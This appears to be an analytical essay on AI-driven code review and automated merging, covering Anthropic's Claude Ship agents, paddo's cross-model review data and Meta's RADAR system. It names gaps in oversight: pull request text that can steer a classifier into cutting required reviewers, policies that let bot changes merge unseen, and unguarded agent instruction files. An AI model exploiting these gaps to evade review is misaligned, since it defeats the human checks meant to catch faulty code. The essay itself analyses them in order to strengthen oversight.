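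Blocking the merge also means that every finding gets some kind of response. The team sorts the responses by whether people fixed the problem, called the finding wrong, said the behaviour was intentional or decided that it didn't matter. Mozilla added an approval gate partly to get this kind of record, which the Claude Code team gets without one. However, "fixed" doesn't prove that a finding was right, especially when an agent made the fix.

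### What the fall in reverts shows

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). So users may have encountered about as many bad changes as before, among many more good ones.

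The share could also have fallen without any improvement in review. Suppose a team merges 1,000 pull requests and reverts 30, or 3%. In a later period, it again merges 1,000 and reverts 30, but it also merges 1,000 extra pull requests, mostly small and harmless, and reverts six of those. The share is now 36 out of 2,000, or 1.8%, which is a 40% fall. With agents, small changes take very little effort, so some shift of this kind seems likely.

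Counting reverts also misses some mistakes, because the team can switch off a faulty feature or fix it in a new pull request, and neither would normally count as a revert. The team put a lot of work into making mistakes easy to undo during the same broad effort that moved most of the reading to machines, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The figures also come from the company that sells the reviewer.

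Still, if the process had let through a lot of bad code, the revert rate would probably have risen, and the reported rate fell. The team doesn't yet have a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically requires more approvals when reverts or incidents rise, and its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human approval.

The team also tests the reviewer every day on past pull requests that caused incidents or had to be reverted. This is a good way to stop the reviewer from getting worse, but the test contains only bugs that somebody eventually noticed.

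paddo objects that every reviewer in the process is Claude. If Claude has a blind spot, several copies of Claude will probably share it, and a vote among them won't help. paddo's own logs contain 51 cases in which a model from another company reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, the second model found at least one serious bug that held up when Claude checked it. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

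These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and some may have entered the code between the two reviews. The logs also don't show what a second review by Claude would have found, and AI reviewers often find new problems when run again. But in paddo's separate tests, models often repeated their own mistakes from run to run while a different model avoided them. A second model seems well worth trying on changes that no person will read.

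### What Claude Ship leaves to people

When Anthropic launched its Code Review product in March 2026, it said the tool wouldn't approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". By November, it offered an agent that could approve them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) presents three agents for customers. Code Review posts findings, PR Steward fixes problems, and Claude Approvals decides whether a pull request has the approvals it needs.

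PR Steward acts on feedback from Code Review as well as from people, so a false finding can lead to a code change before a person has read the finding or the change. After each push, PR Steward posts a comment explaining what it changed and how to undo it, and developers can tell it to stop. Anthropic designed it not to approve or merge anything.

Claude Approvals follows a policy file that the team writes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a rule can cover a set of files and set how many people must approve changes to them and whether Claude may approve. For example, billing code might need approval from two people, while test data might need approval from one person once Code Review has passed. Rules can also depend on facts, such as the number of changed lines, or on a classifier's output. If several rules apply, the strictest one is used.

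The author can count toward the required number of people, so a rule that requires one person may not require anyone else to look at the change. If a bot wrote the pull request and the rule requires zero people, the change can merge without anyone seeing it. Letting Claude approve changes doesn't start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed unless the policy also requires Code Review to pass.

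GitHub may also count Claude's approval as the one approval a project requires. According to paddo, an agent's approval never counts as a person's on the Claude Code team. A customer who copies the team's process without noticing this difference could end up with less human review than the team has.

Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, criticises one of Anthropic's starter policies for letting an author merge almost anything once Code Review passes, including changes to the files that instruct AI agents. Claude Approvals always requires a person to approve changes to its own policy and a few other files, but not to common instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. Someone could merge a bad instruction there that affects every agent's later work.

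Mawer also points to a warning in Anthropic's documentation that the text of a pull request can steer a classifier's answer and reduce the number of reviewers the change needs. Mawer proposes that classifiers be allowed to add reviewers but never remove them. Wrongly adding the security team creates a little unnecessary work, but if a classifier wrongly labels a change as routine, nobody reviews it.

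This is a sensible rule for a project that accepts code from strangers. It would slow down the Claude Code team, which saves time by letting a classifier decide that nobody needs to approve a change. A team could compromise by using fixed rules to remove reviewers from some pull requests, such as those that change only documentation, and using classifiers to add reviewers to all others.

Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe mode, which shows what the policy would decide without enforcing it. A team could use this period to check how often people find a real problem in a change that the policy would have let through.

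Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic that suits the product well. A customer had misunderstood some documentation, and a product manager asked Anthropic's Slack agent whether a fix was underway. The agent opened a pull request, Code Review found no blocking issues, a documentation reviewer signed off, and the change merged that evening. Few people would want two engineers to review a correction like that. For ordinary use of Code Review, though, Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* tells teams to require approval from a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code.

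### How Meta's RADAR chooses changes

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives much more detailed results for a similar idea. It describes RADAR, a system that reviews and merges changes it classifies as low-risk and sends the rest to people. Meta built it because the number of changes per developer had risen by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and a falling share were reviewed within 24 hours. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

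RADAR first checks whether a change is eligible. It excludes open-source code, code that falls under US financial reporting law, and anything that already requires extra reviews. An employee's change must also have acceptable test results and avoid certain files and phrases. The employee needs a suitable role or recent coding experience and must belong to an on-call rotation, whose members respond when something breaks.

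For AI agents, Meta looks at the record of each runbook, a prepared set of instructions for one type of change. Over the previous 60 days, the runbook must have caused no production incidents, and people must rarely have rejected or reverted its changes. Meta also limits how much each runbook can merge per day.

The next check is a risk score from a machine learning model that predicts how likely a change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Meta expresses its thresholds as percentiles. At P5, only the 5% of changes with the lowest risk scores qualify, while at P50 the lower-scoring half do.

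| Source of the change | Usual risk threshold | Part that people play |
|---|---|---|
| Script that makes a fixed, predictable edit | None | Approve the script in advance |
| AI runbook on Meta's list of trusted ones | P50 | Can object before the merge |
| Other AI agents | P20 | Can object before the merge |
| Employee | P5 | Review after the merge, unless RADAR waives it |

Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds. One has relaxed its threshold for bots so much that it effectively relies on the language model's review instead.

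That review is the last main check. The model sorts each part of the change into safe categories, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and looks for signs of risk, such as a logic error or a security hole. It can approve the change only if every part fits a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. If it finds any sign of risk, the change goes to a person. The paper doesn't report how often the model is right when its confidence is 8, so the threshold is best read as a setting that Meta can adjust.

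An approved bot change merges after a set period unless a person rejects it first. As with the kernel networking list's delayed reviews, silence may mean that someone looked and agreed, or that nobody looked. Adams and colleagues don't report how often people objected.

By contrast, an employee whose change passes can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards, or wait for an ordinary review. Changes that then pass a stricter set of checks need no human review at all. Reviewing after the merge removes the wait but lets a bug reach production before the reviewer sees it. It makes the most sense where a team can quickly undo a change, and the least where a mistake could delete data or expose private information.

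### Whether RADAR shows that human review is unnecessary

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it merged had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes. These results show that a company can merge many changes this way without an obvious disaster, but they don't show that human review was adding nothing.

RADAR picks changes that are unlikely to cause trouble and leaves the riskier ones to people, so we would expect its changes to cause incidents much less often even if both groups got the same review. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If ten of 1,000 changes cause incidents, the score flags 100 changes, six of which cause incidents, and passes 900, four of which do. The incident rate is then 6% among the flagged changes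 and 0.44% among the rest.

That is more than a thirteenfold difference from sorting alone. RADAR's other checks then remove many more risky changes, so sorting could plausibly explain most of the fiftyfold difference.

The way Meta calculates the rates may also make RADAR look safer than it is. Meta counts reverts and incidents as a share of the changes RADAR *reviewed*, including about 200,000 that it didn't merge. Some of those may never have been merged, so they couldn't have been reverted. If all the reverts came from the 331,720 changes that RADAR merged, its revert rate per merged change would be about 1.6 times as high. One third would become a little over half, and one fiftieth about one thirty-first. The real correction depends on what happened to the other changes, which the paper doesn't report.

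Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from P25 to P50, and Adams and colleagues say that this did not reduce safety. But they report RADAR's approval rate (60.31%) only after the change, and they give only overall figures for reverts and incidents. Readers therefore can't check how much the approval rate rose or whether incidents rose with it.

A footnote may contain better evidence. Domain experts examined every production incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. This addresses the right question, but it relies on hindsight and covers only incidents. A reviewer might still have caught lesser bugs, or code that will be hard to maintain.

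Adams and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They call their estimates observational, note that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, and warn that incidents and reverts don't capture every kind of harm.

Meta could run a stronger test by sending a random half of the changes that RADAR approves to human reviewers before merging, then comparing the results for the two halves. RADAR does up to 25,000 reviews a day, so Meta would have plenty of data. The reviews that employees' changes receive after merging could also show how often a person finds something that RADAR missed, but the paper doesn't report what those reviews found.

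Adams and colleagues also say that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would be a reduction of about 77%, or that they took 3.3 times as long, which would be about 70%. The paper doesn't give the times themselves. It also reports a 35% reduction in the time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review.

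### Requiring approval only for some comments

Both companies use risk to decide who must approve a merge. A team could do the same for AI comments and require a person's approval only for some of them, depending on how severe the finding is, who will read it, or whether it can block a merge.

Whether a gate is worthwhile depends on what it saves and what it loses. Let F be the time that a published false comment costs everyone, S the time that a true one saves, and V the time a person needs to check a finding at the gate. With the precision p and the pass rates t and f from the earlier formula, the average time saved per finding is

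(1 − p)(1 − f)F − p(1 − t)S − V

The first term is the benefit of stopping false comments and the second is the cost of discarding true ones.

Suppose 75% of findings are valid, the reviewer approves 90% of the valid ones and 20% of the invalid ones, and each check takes 10 minutes. If a valid finding saves five hours, human approval is worthwhile only when an invalid one wastes more than about 2 hours and 40 minutes. That threshold drops to 65 minutes if a valid finding saves only 40 minutes.

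So it may be a mistake to require approval for the most severe findings, because the reviewer will wrongly discard some of them, and those are the most harmful to lose. The answer changes if the reviewer is more careful. Discarding only 2% of the serious true findings, while still spending 10 minutes on each finding, would lower the first threshold to about 73 minutes. But that much care probably takes longer than 10 minutes.

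The audience is a better reason to require approval, since a false comment does far more harm on a public mailing list. A true comment can also do harm in public if it describes an unfixed security hole. A team could send all findings to the code's author immediately and require approval before anyone outside the project sees them.

For findings that can block a merge, a person could approve the block instead of the comment. The author would see the finding immediately, but it would stop the merge only after someone had confirmed it. This wouldn't hide any true findings, and a false one couldn't hold up a release by itself. A bad change might get through if nobody confirmed a true finding in time, so the team would need someone available to check. Cloudflare does the opposite, letting the AI block a merge and giving people a way to override it.

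Neither Wang nor Adams and colleagues report testing selective approval for comments. The closest evidence in the other cases concerns who sees the AI's output. Kernel subsystems choose who receives Sashiko's reviews, but they haven't compared the options in an experiment. Meta's randomised trials did vary who saw AI suggestions, but those suggestions were fixes for problems that people had already found, so the trials don't show how selective approval would affect false findings.

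### What a team loses when fewer people read the code

Reviewers learn from the code they read, even when they find nothing wrong with it. Wang names this as the second purpose of code review, alongside catching bugs. In Atomic Object's *Here’s What I’m Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, a developer whose team now needs only an AI tool's approval to merge says reviewing was a way to learn about unfamiliar parts of the system, see new patterns and practise explaining technical preferences. The developer is somewhat sad to lose this.

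Nobody on the Claude Code team has a complete mental model of the product, and the team thinks nobody needs one (InfoQ, *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code*, 2026). When engineers want to understand part of the code, they ask Claude to write an explanation. This takes a few minutes, describes the current code, and may well be better than a colleague's memory of how it worked last year.

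But engineers have to know which part to ask about. Someone who has read a hundred ordinary changes to a billing system may notice that the next one breaks an unwritten assumption, while someone who only asks for an explanation of that change may miss it. If people read only the riskiest changes, they will know less of the background they need to judge those changes, and newcomers will have fewer easy changes to learn from.

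This loss could take years to appear in revert rates. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that automated review may spread less knowledge among engineers, but say that a network analysis, which the paper doesn't present, shows the trade-off is currently favourable. This is plausible for the removal of unused code, which teaches a reviewer very little, but less so for changes that employees wrote themselves. Reviewing those changes after the merge would preserve some of the learning, if people still did it when no merge depended on it.

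Responsibility also becomes less clear. The Claude Code team's rule is "You land it, you own it", so whoever merges a small or medium change normally fixes it if it breaks. When something goes wrong, the team examines the whole process instead of looking for someone to blame. This works well if the person who merged the change understands it. But by July, according to Willison, Anthropic's Slack agent was landing 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests, and the person who asked for a change may never have read the code.

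Meta's on-call requirement is practical for employees' changes because it ties automated approval to people who have to respond when something breaks. Changes from AI agents have no such author. Meta can block a runbook that causes an incident, but blocking it doesn't give Meta anyone who can explain why the change seemed safe.

At Mozilla, each published RevMate comment named the reviewer who had approved it. On the Claude Code team, nobody approves an AI comment before it is published, but whoever closes its thread without a fix has to give a reason. If the bug it flagged later causes an incident, the team can see why someone dismissed the warning. An agent could also write that reason, so a team that wants a person to answer for the decision should require a person to close any thread about a serious finding.
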